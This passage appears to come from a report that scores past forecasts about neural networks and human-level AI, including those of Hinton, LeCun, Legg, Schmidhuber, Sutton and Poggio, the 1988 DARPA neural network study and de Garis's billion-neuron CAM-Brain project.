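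Asked about intelligence tests in the same session, he said that answering questions about pictures would be a better form of the Turing test than conversation. Programs like Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned the user's statements back into questions, can fool people who read meaning into the replies. This was a good point about Eliza, but his answer suggests that he did not expect neural networks to first show general ability in typed conversation. He also said that a recent DeepMind network, which had learned a sorting procedure from examples, had made him believe for the first time that deep learning would manage "real reasoning in the not too distant future", which implies that he hadn't believed it before the autumn of 2014.

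His expectations then rose quickly. In May 2015, almost five months too late to count towards his score, he talked to *The Guardian* about Google's work on what he called thought vectors, which were meant to represent a thought as a list of numbers, much as the translation system represented a sentence. The newspaper's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported his prediction that computers would have "common sense" within a decade, and that people might count them as friends soon afterwards. Android Authority (2015) repeated the newspaper's summary that Google was on the brink of algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation "and even flirtation". Hinton said in a Royal Society talk covered by Computing that turning sentences into vectors would let computers learn meaning for themselves.

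By May 2025, when the decade ended, chatbots could explain why a trophy won't fit into a suitcase, hold long conversations and flirt, and some people did regard them as friends. "Common sense" is a loose term, and the models still made mistakes that no adult would make, but on any ordinary reading this was a good forecast. It was also a bold one, made seven and a half years before ChatGPT. No other statement by a pioneer from that period describes the social effect of language models so well.

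He was only partly right about the mechanism. Language models do represent meaning in lists of numbers. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an interview recorded in January 2023, Hinton described words as "just pointers to these big vectors of activity". But a Transformer keeps a separate list for each word or piece of a word and recalculates all of them in every layer, so it never has to fit a whole thought into one list.

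### How close anyone came

Neither Mikolov nor any of the seven pioneers is on record as having made a complete forecast of the modern chatbot before 2015. Such a forecast would have said that one very large network, trained to predict the next word of most of the text on the internet, would learn to translate, answer questions and write programs without separate training for each. It would also have said that a little further tuning would turn the network into an assistant that anyone could talk to.

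They lacked the middle part, the idea that a single predictor of text would acquire many different skills. The 2011 paper arguably implied it, but only for a perfect predictor. If perfect prediction requires understanding, such a predictor must be able to do the sums in a textbook and follow the plot of a novel to guess what comes next. This doesn't establish how much a network of affordable size would understand, which might have been almost nothing until computers were a billion times faster. Only experiments could settle that, and in 2011 the networks were still writing nonsense such as "street forests".

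In August 2015, four years after the text generator, Sutskever expressed doubts to Beyer about unlabelled data. This suggests that he had not yet seen the answer, although he is the person most likely to have seen it early, since he later led the research at OpenAI that settled the question.

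## When they expected human-level AI

Most of the pioneers either gave no date for human-level AI or expected it much later than now seems likely. Of the seven, only Legg published odds before 2015. Schmidhuber had predicted something larger and vaguer than human-level AI for 2040. Hinton gave only one precise date, in 2015, when he said he expected human-level AI in 2070 at the earliest.

### Hinton's dates

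In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a machine learning conference at the Royal Society in London. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had just brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience, was there too. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) described finding the two talking afterwards. Hinton was saying that he did not expect AI to be achieved for decades, "no sooner than 2070."

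Hinton's remark gives a number, and a journalist wrote it down at the time, which isn't true of most of the expectations attributed to him. But he made it in a crowded hall, not as a considered forecast, and it came too late to count towards his score. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told *The Guardian* that year, that computers would have common sense within a decade. He could have held both views only if he thought that machines would need about 45 more years to match the human mind after they acquired common sense.

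The date was also late by the standards of his field in 2015. Bostrom had recently polled AI researchers, and Khatchadourian gives their median answer as a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050.

Hinton changed his mind in 2023, shortly before he left Google. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told the *New York Times*, as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Counted from 2023, that means 2053 to 2073 or later, which agrees well with his 2015 remark. The memory is unflattering, so there is little reason to doubt it. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a profile based on long conversations with Hinton, likewise says that he did not anticipate how quickly neural networks would improve in the 2010s.

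*The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) summarises his reasons for the change, which concern the brain. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. If a network with a hundredth of the connections can hold hundreds of times the knowledge, its learning method may be better than the brain's. Hinton had spent decades looking for a more brain-like replacement for backpropagation. If he believed the brain had the better method, that would explain why he had expected machines to take so long to catch up, though he may have had other reasons.

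His estimates have kept moving closer since then. In April 2025 he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of it within ten, according to PPC Land (2025). Ten years from then is 2035, at least 35 years earlier than the date he had given a decade before, and for a more demanding achievement. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that he expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within ten years.

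### LeCun, Bengio and Ng

In February 2014, a few weeks after he began running Facebook's AI laboratory, LeCun told Piatetsky (2014) in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* that it was "clearly a matter of time" before machines rivalled human intelligence, but he refused to say how long it would take. He compared research to driving fast in thick fog on what seems to be an open road but is really a car park with a brick wall at the far end. Perceptrons, rule-based systems, the neural networks of the 1980s and support vector machines had each produced a period of wild optimism and then a backlash, and he thought deep learning might follow the same pattern.

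He also objected to drawing conclusions from exponential growth. Many processes follow an S-shaped curve such as

y = L / (1 + e^(−kt))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t is the time measured from the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, e^(−kt) is so large that the 1 makes no difference, and y is almost exactly Le^(kt), an ordinary exponential. Nobody who has only the early data can tell the two apart. This is a sound objection to anyone who predicts human-level AI by extending a line on a graph. It applies equally to sceptics, because a curve that will flatten one day may still have a long way to climb first.

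LeCun's one dated prediction in that interview was that many top universities would have data science departments in ten years, and they do. But in May 2014, when a Reddit user asked him which applications of machine learning would be biggest in the coming decade, he named language understanding and natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars, and robots for jobs such as maintenance (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). By May 2024 hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in a few American cities, but maintenance robots were still rare. His prediction about dialogue came true within the decade, and he made it eight years before ChatGPT. He deserves more credit for it than he usually gets. He did not connect it with human-level AI, which he still thought was decades away when Castellanos (2017) interviewed him for *Facebook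 AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

Before 2015, Bengio seems not to have predicted a year for human-level AI. A reporter consulted him, LeCun and other researchers for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), published a few weeks after the cut-off. One of those researchers said that the field was far from building a machine with even a mouse's intelligence, and that people in it would be "baffled" to do so in the near future. The introduction to MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), an interview with Bengio, said that people worried about dangerously intelligent machines were misunderstanding the state of computer science.

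A forum post about that interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, reports that Ng expected human-level AI later than either of them did. He reportedly thought it was ridiculously far away and that predicting anything more than five years ahead was useless. In 2015 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had been quicker than any of the others to bet on larger networks, but he did not expect them to lead to human-level AI any time soon.

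### Schmidhuber's Omega point

Schmidhuber (2003) was less reluctant. In *The New AI*, he extrapolated from the gaps between what he considered the greatest moments in the history of computing. He arrived at a possible "2015 upheaval", then faster and faster revolutions ending in an "Omega point" around 2040. A series in which each gap is half the last gives these dates. If the 2015 upheaval came 25 years after the one before it, the next gaps would be 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, and their total would approach 25 years, bringing the series to 2040.

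LeCun's complaint about futurists applies here, since the method assumes that nothing will ever slow the process down. Schmidhuber himself called the forecast very naive, speculative and driven by wishful thinking. Three years later, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he found a similar pattern in 40,000 years of human history. In the abstract, he asked whether the pattern was merely a by-product of how people remember the past. That possibility undermines the date, because people remember recent events in more detail, so recent milestones will always seem closer together.

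AI did go through an upheaval around 2015, but Schmidhuber had written "if any" after "upheaval", so his prediction would not have been wrong either way. He was confident only that it would involve universal learning algorithms and something like his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. *2006*, an essay on the history and future of AI (Schmidhuber, 2007), again treated the arrival of provably optimal methods of this kind as the most important recent event in the field. The actual upheaval came from networks trained by backpropagation, about which almost nobody could prove anything useful, and his own LSTM had a large part in it.

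His claims about hardware were better founded. In the same essay, he blamed the failed predictions of the 1960s and 1970s on computers that had only a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power. He also wrote that most of the recent progress had come from faster computers rather than new algorithms, and that computing power per euro was growing about a thousandfold each decade.

In March 2015, again just after this report's cutoff, Schmidhuber answered questions on Reddit. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* records his estimates that the largest LSTMs had about a billion connections, that a trillion would soon cost the same, and that matching the brain's thousand trillion might take another decade or so. He also wrote that many language tasks would "perhaps soon become trivial" for large recurrent networks. Models have since reached a trillion connections, and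 most of the progress he predicted on language has happened, though with Transformers instead of recurrent networks. The largest models of 2026 are still far short of a thousand trillion. When another user asked where the field would be in 5, 10 and 20 years, he skipped the ten-year question as too difficult. For 2035 he predicted that a small portable device would have the computing power of a human brain, but said he had no idea what would follow from that.

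### Sutton's odds and Poggio's twenty years

Two eminent researchers outside the seven made forecasts that are easier to score. One was Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning. In an undated set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 10 per cent that it would never happen. The slides come from about November 2015, when Khatchadourian reported matching odds from him.

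In them, Sutton also plotted the strength of the best programs for the board game Go, which had risen steadily since about 2005, and extended the line to a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. The trend was real, but it reflected one family of search methods. AlphaGo combined search with deep networks and was much stronger than the trend predicted.

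Sutton gave the same odds for 2030 and 2040 when he won the Turing Award in 2025, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Repeating the forecast ten years later in effect made it more optimistic. Suppose that 10 of his original 25 percentage points for 2030 covered the years before 2025. Once those years had passed without human-level AI, the chance of reaching it by 2030 would have fallen to 15 out of 90, or about 17 per cent, but he said 25 again. He doubts that language models will lead to full intelligence, and *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) still argued that future systems will learn from their own experience instead of human data.

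Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who had worked for decades on vision and the theory of learning, made a much less accurate prediction. In October 2014 he told an interviewer that describing a picture in words was among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine. Khatchadourian reports that Poggio expected it to require another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". A convolutional network processed the picture, and an LSTM like the ones in Sutskever's translation system wrote the sentence.

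Poggio replied that the network had only learned automatic associations between objects and words and did not understand the picture. "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing, in which case I am wrong," he added. His defence has some merit, because the research centre he led at MIT was aiming for a system that could answer several kinds of question about a picture of people interacting, and the captioning networks of 2014 could not do that. But general-purpose chatbots could by 2023, nine years after he spoke, so he was wrong on this stricter reading too. He reconsidered quickly. In a June essay, *What if*, Poggio (2015) noted that deep networks were doing "more and more of everything quite well" and wondered whether researchers already had the basic answer.

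Poggio was an expert on the exact problem he was asked about, and the parts of the solution were already in print, including the translation paper, which had appeared the month before his interview. If he could be wrong by twenty years about an advance that was one month away, other experts' long estimates from that time also deserve little weight.

### Legg's distribution

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of every year. At the end of 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then gave a more exact forecast, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average of his distribution, and 2018 to 2036 as the range he was 90 per cent sure of. He also predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had arrived when it did.

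On 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, on the condition that nothing like a nuclear war intervened, and named the shape of the curve as log-normal. A log-normal curve describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. It rises fairly steeply to a peak and falls away slowly, which suits a technology that can't arrive before today but could take far longer than expected. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix the whole curve:

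mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mode is the most likely value, and the median is the point with half the probability on either side. Counting in years from the end of 2009, Legg's mode is 15 and his mean is 18. The rest follows:

1. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 18/15 = 1.2. So σ² is about 0.12 and σ about 0.35.
2. The median is 18 × e^(−σ²/2), or about 16.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.
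3. Leaving 5 per cent of the probability at each end gives 16.9 × e^(±1.645σ), or 9.5 and 30.1 years. That is a range from 2019 to 2040.

The upper limit is about four years later than the one Legg stated, but he may have measured the range differently. "Credibility region" often means the shortest range that holds 90 per cent of the probability. Because this curve is weighted toward earlier dates, the shortest range starts and ends earlier. It runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, about a year from what he wrote.

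People often shorten Legg's forecast to "50 per cent by 2028", but 2028 was his mean, not his median. His curve gives a 57 per cent chance of human-level AI by the start of 2028 and 63 per cent by the end. Legg added to the confusion in a 2011 interview, where he gave 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. His curve gives more than 99 per cent by 2050, so the interview answers were much less confident about the distant future, which seems wiser.

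Legg's even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 therefore match the 2011 interview better than the blog post. The Decoder adds that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and that full AGI would cover exceptional achievements like new scientific theories. His date has hardly moved in a quarter of a century if "roughly human level" meant minimal AGI in 2009, but it has slipped into the early 2030s if the phrase meant full AGI.

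According to the 2009 curve, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 would be about 34 per cent. Legg's estimate of 50 per cent therefore implies that progress had encouraged him, even if his date had not changed.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, raised the best objection in the comments on the 2009 post. He asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window when other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience had very different estimates. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist, as someone who strongly disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right",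 but thought cognitive science had little to offer. This was a weak answer, because when experts disagree by decades about a machine that nobody knows how to build, the range should be wide, even if the middle of it turns out to be correct.

### Legg's supporting claims

Legg gave reasons for his date, which can be scored separately. The first was computing power. He had plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test that times a machine solving equations. He predicted that the trend would roughly hold and reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine at the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸, and the American computer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. The record was about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ when Legg wrote, so he had predicted more than 500-fold growth by 2020. The actual growth was about 250-fold, which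 makes his prediction very good for an eleven-year forecast.

Legg also expected 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030. That now looks out of reach on LINPACK, the test he chose, where the record was still below 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. But his forecast was about right for AI, the purpose he had in mind, because AI training needs much less precise arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ of these less precise operations a second, already reaches 10²⁰.

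Legg was too optimistic about ordinary computers. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave in October 2009, in which he assumed that desktops doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s. The best consumer graphics card of 2022 did less than a tenth of that in standard arithmetic. In the same talk, Legg correctly expected that there would still be no practical theory of how to make such machines safe.

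Legg's second claim was that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models, slow feature analysis etc." would produce something powerful enough to fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AGI. Researchers had mostly dropped Hinton's deep belief networks by the middle of that period, and none of the other three methods became important in leading systems. In more general terms, he was predicting large layered models that learn to generate sequences, such as GPT-2, which appeared in the tenth year. His "etc." allowed for other methods, but someone who worked only on the four he named would have missed the Transformer.

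He was also wrong that computing power had stopped being the obstacle. The networks that eventually worked needed far more of it than anyone was using in 2009, and the companies that build them still compete for chips.

Third, Legg expected hints from neuroscience to narrow the search. He was most hopeful about reinforcement learning, because several experts had told him they would understand the brain's version within ten years. AI developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training. But most of the knowledge in those models comes from predicting text, and brain research contributed little to that method.

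At the end of 2011 Legg added a shorter-term prediction. Within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them. The closest match came in May 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single Transformer that could play video games, caption pictures, hold a crude conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but had no hearing. Taken literally, Legg's prediction was about two and a half years too early, though researchers could probably have built something similar in 2019 if they had tried. He also had some control over the result, because Gato came from his own company.

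### A right date with partly wrong reasons

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg will have predicted the date almost exactly, nearly twenty years ahead, even though his theory was wrong about which algorithms would matter and where they would come from. Whether that would count as foresight depends on how he arrived at the date.

By his own account, Legg had been predicting 2025 since about 1999. Hinton's deep belief networks date from 2006, and Legg described his close study of neuroscience as new in 2009, so these later reasons cannot have produced the date. If it had depended on deep belief networks standing in for the cortex by 2019, its success would be luck. Instead, the later reasons reassured him that the algorithms would be ready in time.

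Legg more likely based his date on the hardware trend, which held up. Someone forecasting from hardware doesn't need to know which algorithm will succeed. They only need to assume that once computing power is cheap enough, many people will try many methods and some will work. That is roughly what happened after 2012. So Legg could be wrong about every method he named and still deserve credit for the date.

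Two things reduce the credit Legg deserves for his forecast. First, the hardware argument gives a date only if one knows how much computing power human-level AI needs, and in 2009 nobody did. Estimates based on the brain differed by factors of thousands, and with computing power doubling every year or so, a thousandfold error moves the date by ten years or more. Second, other people made similar forecasts. Tim Tyler commented on Legg's post that his own estimate, made in October 2008, gave the same year. Dates in the 2020s were fairly common among people who extrapolated hardware trends, though rare among researchers building neural networks. A correct date would therefore be better evidence for the hardware argument than for any special insight of Legg's.

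His most impressive act may have been to keep publishing the same numerical forecast every year, where anyone could check it, even though the belief behind it was unfashionable. He wrote in a reply that most AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It would be odd to call them less than human in those fields. But they still make elementary mistakes, and people supervise most of their longer projects. Robots are much less capable than people at ordinary physical work, although that matters only for definitions that include it. No model has met Legg's strict test for minimal AGI. A system must pass every typical cognitive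 task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | 2003 | Possible upheaval in 2015; "Omega point" around 2040 | First part too hedged to score; second open |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025; 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Open |
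| Legg | 2009 | 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 | Two years too early |
| Legg | 2011 | Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | At least two and a half years too early |
| LeCun | 2014 | Dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots among the biggest applications by 2024 | Right about dialogue, partly right about cars, too early for robots |
| Poggio | 2014 | At least 20 years until machines can describe images | Too late by 11 years or more |
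| Sutton | About 2015 | Computer Go champion in 2025 | Eight or nine years too late |
| Sutton | About 2015 | Human-level AI: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never | Open |
| Hinton | 2015 | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | Open, but Hinton gave it up in 2023 |

The main forecasts are all still open. Legg gave 2025 as the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, not as a deadline, so the lack of general agreement that it had arrived by the end of that year doesn't refute him. His forecast put the chance of arrival by now at almost exactly 50%, so neither outcome would have been surprising.

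The end of 2030 will be more informative. Legg's curve gives a 73 per cent chance of human-level AI by then, and Sutton gave 25 per cent. If it has arrived, Legg's Brier score will be 0.07 and Sutton's 0.56, where lower is better. If it hasn't, Legg will score 0.53 and Sutton 0.06. Judges will first have to agree on what counts as human-level AI, and Sutton set a demanding condition. On his slides, it comes when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. Engineers could build a machine that does all human mental work without understanding intelligence that well, and Sutton could then say that what he forecast had not happened.

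It is already fairly clear that Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ng and Poggio tended to expect human-level AI too late. Sutton made the same error about Go. Legg's predictions were mostly too early, and his errors were much smaller. The first four had honourable reasons for caution. They had lived through at least one collapse of confidence in neural networks, Hinton had made over-optimistic promises as a student, and LeCun could list the earlier waves of hype by name. They had learned that AI takes longer than its enthusiasts expect, and they kept assuming this after it was no longer true.

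## Enthusiasts of the 1980s and 1990s whose dates failed

In the late 1980s advisers urged the Pentagon to spend $400 million on neural networks, and dozens of new companies were selling programs and machines to run them. A few years later a laboratory near Kyoto promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most of these efforts achieved little at the time, as the pioneers who later refused to give dates had seen. Surprisingly few of the enthusiasts made forecasts that can be checked.

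This section covers failed forecasts that named proponents of neural networks made between 1980 and 1999. Each forecast gave a date or a number of years, predicted something that can be checked, and has dated wording that can be traced to a document from the time. Four forecasts qualify, from two individuals and one committee.

The best-known boast about neural networks came too early to belong in this section, and it had no deadline, so its timing could not be proved wrong. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints an article from February 1989, reports that Frank Rosenblatt promoted his perceptron in 1958 by saying it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The *New York Times* headline called the machine an embryo.

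### The DARPA study

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, largely gave up on neural networks after Minsky and Papert's critique. In the summer of 1987 a conference on neural networks in San Diego drew about 2,000 people, and DARPA commissioned a national review. The review's final report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), says its panels heard some 250 presentations in five months. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before he died, asked what use neural networks were, how anyone knew that, and what other techniques could do the same job.

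Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the review, wrote in a foreword dated June 1988 that neural networks "will provide the next major advance in computing technology". He was right about the direction, but AlexNet came 24 years later, and he gets no credit for timing because he gave no date. A bolder remark, that the future of machine intelligence "is not AI", appears in *Military Funding*, a page on a Swarthmore College website. It isn't counted here because the page takes it from a later essay, gives no date and calls him Janet Lupo.

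The forecast for which the study gave a date was about hardware. It rated machines by how many connections they could store and how many they could process in a second. Processing a connection means doing one multiplication and one addition. The tools of 1988 processed roughly 10⁷ connections a second. On the same scale, a fly rated 10⁹ and a human 10¹⁶. The study forecast that new technology would store about 10¹⁰ connections and process about 10¹² a second "over the next five or six years", or by about 1994.

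This would have been a 100,000-fold increase in speed, and a more than 8,000-fold increase over the best experimental machine, which was supposed to reach 120 million connections a second. Computers that double in speed every 18 months become only 16 times faster in six years. To make up the difference, the study relied on chips that would store weights as electrical resistances, stacks of up to several thousand such chips, and optical devices that would store weights as holograms. Several members of the panel that assessed these technologies were developing them.

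Popular Science put the prediction more simply, reporting that electronic networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system in five years. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, said, "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons."

No neural network machine of 1994 combined that speed with that much storage. The US government's supercomputer ASCI Red reached about 10¹² multiplications and additions a second on a standard test in 1999, five years late, and it wasn't designed for neural networks. In 2013 a group that included Ng trained the first network with more than 10¹⁰ connections, using graphics chips (GPUs). The study had also predicted that gallium arsenide, a faster but more expensive material than silicon, would be usable for neural networks within five years. Instead, researchers waited for better silicon chips. Defense Media Network dates the change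 to the GPUs that Nvidia released in 2009, on which researchers ran algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s.

In the study's defence, its forecast assumed that the new technology would be funded. Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported that the study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, or about $50 million a year. DARPA committed $33 million for the first 17 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and would then decide whether to continue. The commitment came to about $23 million a year. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* adds that much of the money was for comparing neural networks with an established statistical method on speed, accuracy and cost. This was a sensible use of the money and close to what Feynman had asked for.

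MIT Lincoln Laboratory also warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", and by the late 1990s the field had done so. This was the study's best prediction, though it had no date either.

The study was not uniformly optimistic. Its director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, complained about hype and extravagant claims. The study called it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace rule-based AI, and predicted that they would "find a niche" beside it. It predicted the hardware much too early and greatly underestimated what people would eventually do with that hardware.

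### The neurocomputer companies

The demonstrations of the time were impressive. The Popular Science article opens with Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's partner on the Boltzmann machine, playing a tape to a packed lecture hall at Columbia University. The tape featured NetTalk, a network of about 300 units and 10,000 connections, progressing from babble to recognisable words as it learned to pronounce English text. The audience burst into applause. After training on 1,000 words, NetTalk built up a pronouncing dictionary of 20,000 words within a week.

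Investors were interested too. In *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S.*, Johnson described dozens of small companies competing for capital, and programs already on sale whose sellers claimed they could predict the stock market. Some firms sold neurocomputers, which were machines or plug-in boards built to run neural networks. The best known was Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer Corporation (HNC) of San Diego, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen co-founded.

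Few people seemed to need the special hardware. By MIT Lincoln Laboratory's figures, HNC's ANZA board processed 45,000 connections a second, while a Sun 3, an ordinary workstation, processed 250,000. Every neural network that the study found in practical use ran on a personal computer. Tom Schwartz, a consultant to the industry, told Popular Science that 99 per cent of what people called neural nets were simulations on conventional processors. The panel that assessed simulation hardware concluded, correctly, that researchers needed better hardware, but it was hardly neutral. Its members included Hecht-Nielsen and a colleague from HNC, as well as people from TRW and SAIC, which made competing machines.

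The most precise forecast for the industry came from Market Intelligence Research Corporation, a Californian firm. It grouped neural networks with fuzzy logic, a way of programming with degrees of truth that Japanese manufacturers were building into washing machines. According to Tech Monitor, the firm expected the combined market to grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 1998, with neural networks growing at 46 per cent a year and fuzzy logic at 76 per cent. It thought the two markets were about equal in 1991, so each was worth roughly $150 million:

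- neural networks: $150 million × 1.46⁷ ≈ $2.1 billion
- fuzzy logic: $150 million × 1.76⁷ ≈ $7.8 billion

The total comes out correctly at about $9.9 billion, but the firm's forecasts for neural networks are inconsistent. It said they would overtake fuzzy logic in the middle of the decade, yet by its own growth rates they would have been less than a third the size of fuzzy logic in 1998.

The count excludes the firm's forecast for 1998 because a company that sells market reports isn't a proponent, and because the true figure would depend on whether one counts washing machines with fuzzy controllers. The firm correctly predicted that neither technology would challenge the leading processor designs before the end of the century.

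### De Garis's billion neurons

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, made the clearest failed forecast of the period. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001 and said the breakthrough was "either less than a year away, or at most only a few years away".

His confidence came from earlier work on a simulated four-legged creature called LIZZY. He had used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to produce small networks that made LIZZY walk, turn, peck and mate. Nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked. He thought the obstacle was his Macintosh, which slowed down with each additional network, so he set out to evolve networks on much faster machines.

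De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, written in December 1998, described the method that the project had arrived at:

1. Start with a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. Give each cell a short instruction such as "grow straight" or "turn left". Together the instructions act as the module's genes.
2. Place neurons in the cube and let them grow wiring through the blank cells by following the instructions.
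3. Send signals into the module and score how closely its output matches what a person has asked for, such as a wave of a certain shape.
4. Keep the instructions of the best modules, mix and alter them, and repeat for 200 to 600 generations.
5. Connect thousands of finished modules according to a plan that a person has drawn up.

Evolving one module could take 60,000 trials, each with up to 1,000 updates of all 13,824 cells, or up to 829 billion cell updates in total. The group's existing machine, which MIT had designed, needed 69 minutes for this, so 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. The new machine would perform 150 billion updates a second and finish a module in a few seconds.

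Besides the problem of speed, the scheme required people to decide what each module should do and how the modules should fit together, because De Garis had automated only the construction of small networks. A module had room for one neuron in every block of 12 cells, or 1,152 in all, so a billion neurons would need about 868,000 modules. At a hundred modules a day, designing them would take about 24 years. Backpropagation succeeded largely because it automatically determines what each part of a network should do.

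De Garis was slow to give up the date. According to the notice for a 1997 talk at George Mason University, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, his group had already created circuits with 10 million neurons and expected to reach its target on time. In December 1998 de Garis and colleagues expected at most 40 million neurons in 1999, but added that "the billion figure is still reachable if we really want". They also announced that ATR would build its first artificial brain in 1999, to control a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko.

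The machine ended up with 74.5 million neurons, about 7 per cent of the target. The 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed it as the most complex artificial brain. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, an account of a visit to the Colorado company that built the machine, reported that the kitten walked only in a simulation on a laptop. ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001.

De Garis did better on one of his intermediate targets. In an undated abstract from the project's early years, he wrote that it might be feasible to evolve artificial nervous systems with a million neurons within five years. By his own account he had ten million by 1997, but he never showed that they could do anything useful together.

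### Four failures, or one

| Person | Year | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widrow's DARPA study | 1988 | Hardware for 10¹⁰ connections at 10¹² a second | About 1994 | General supercomputer in 1999; neural network of that size in 2013 | 5 for the hardware, 19 for the network |
| Jackel | 1995 | A theory of why big networks work | 2000 | None by 2000, and no conclusive one two decades later | More than 20 |
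| De Garis | 1996 | Artificial brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | 74.5 million neurons; project closed | 25 so far |
| De Garis, with Korkin and Shimohara | 1998 | Artificial brain to control a robot kitten | 1999 | Kitten still a simulation in about 2001 | At least 1 |

Larry Jackel is on the list because of the dinner he lost to Vapnik.

A stricter rule would count only unconditional predictions by individuals that a working system would exist by a certain date. It would exclude the DARPA forecast, which came from a committee and depended on funding, and Jackel's, which was about a theory rather than a system. That leaves de Garis, whose two forecasts belong to one project. He is the least typical of the three because he evolved his networks instead of training them by backpropagation. The stricter rule would therefore leave no mainstream neural network researcher on the list.

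Mainstream researchers may also have made rash predictions that are now lost, because people express enthusiasm mostly in talks, grant applications, sales brochures and business plans, and few of these survive. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists the talks that its panels heard, including two by Hecht-Nielsen, one by Jackel on the funding of neural networks, and one by a venture capitalist on financing a neural network company. If anyone made rash promises about the next five years, they probably did so in those talks, but the list gives only titles and dates. DARPA also received nearly 300 position papers from people seeking funding for their work.

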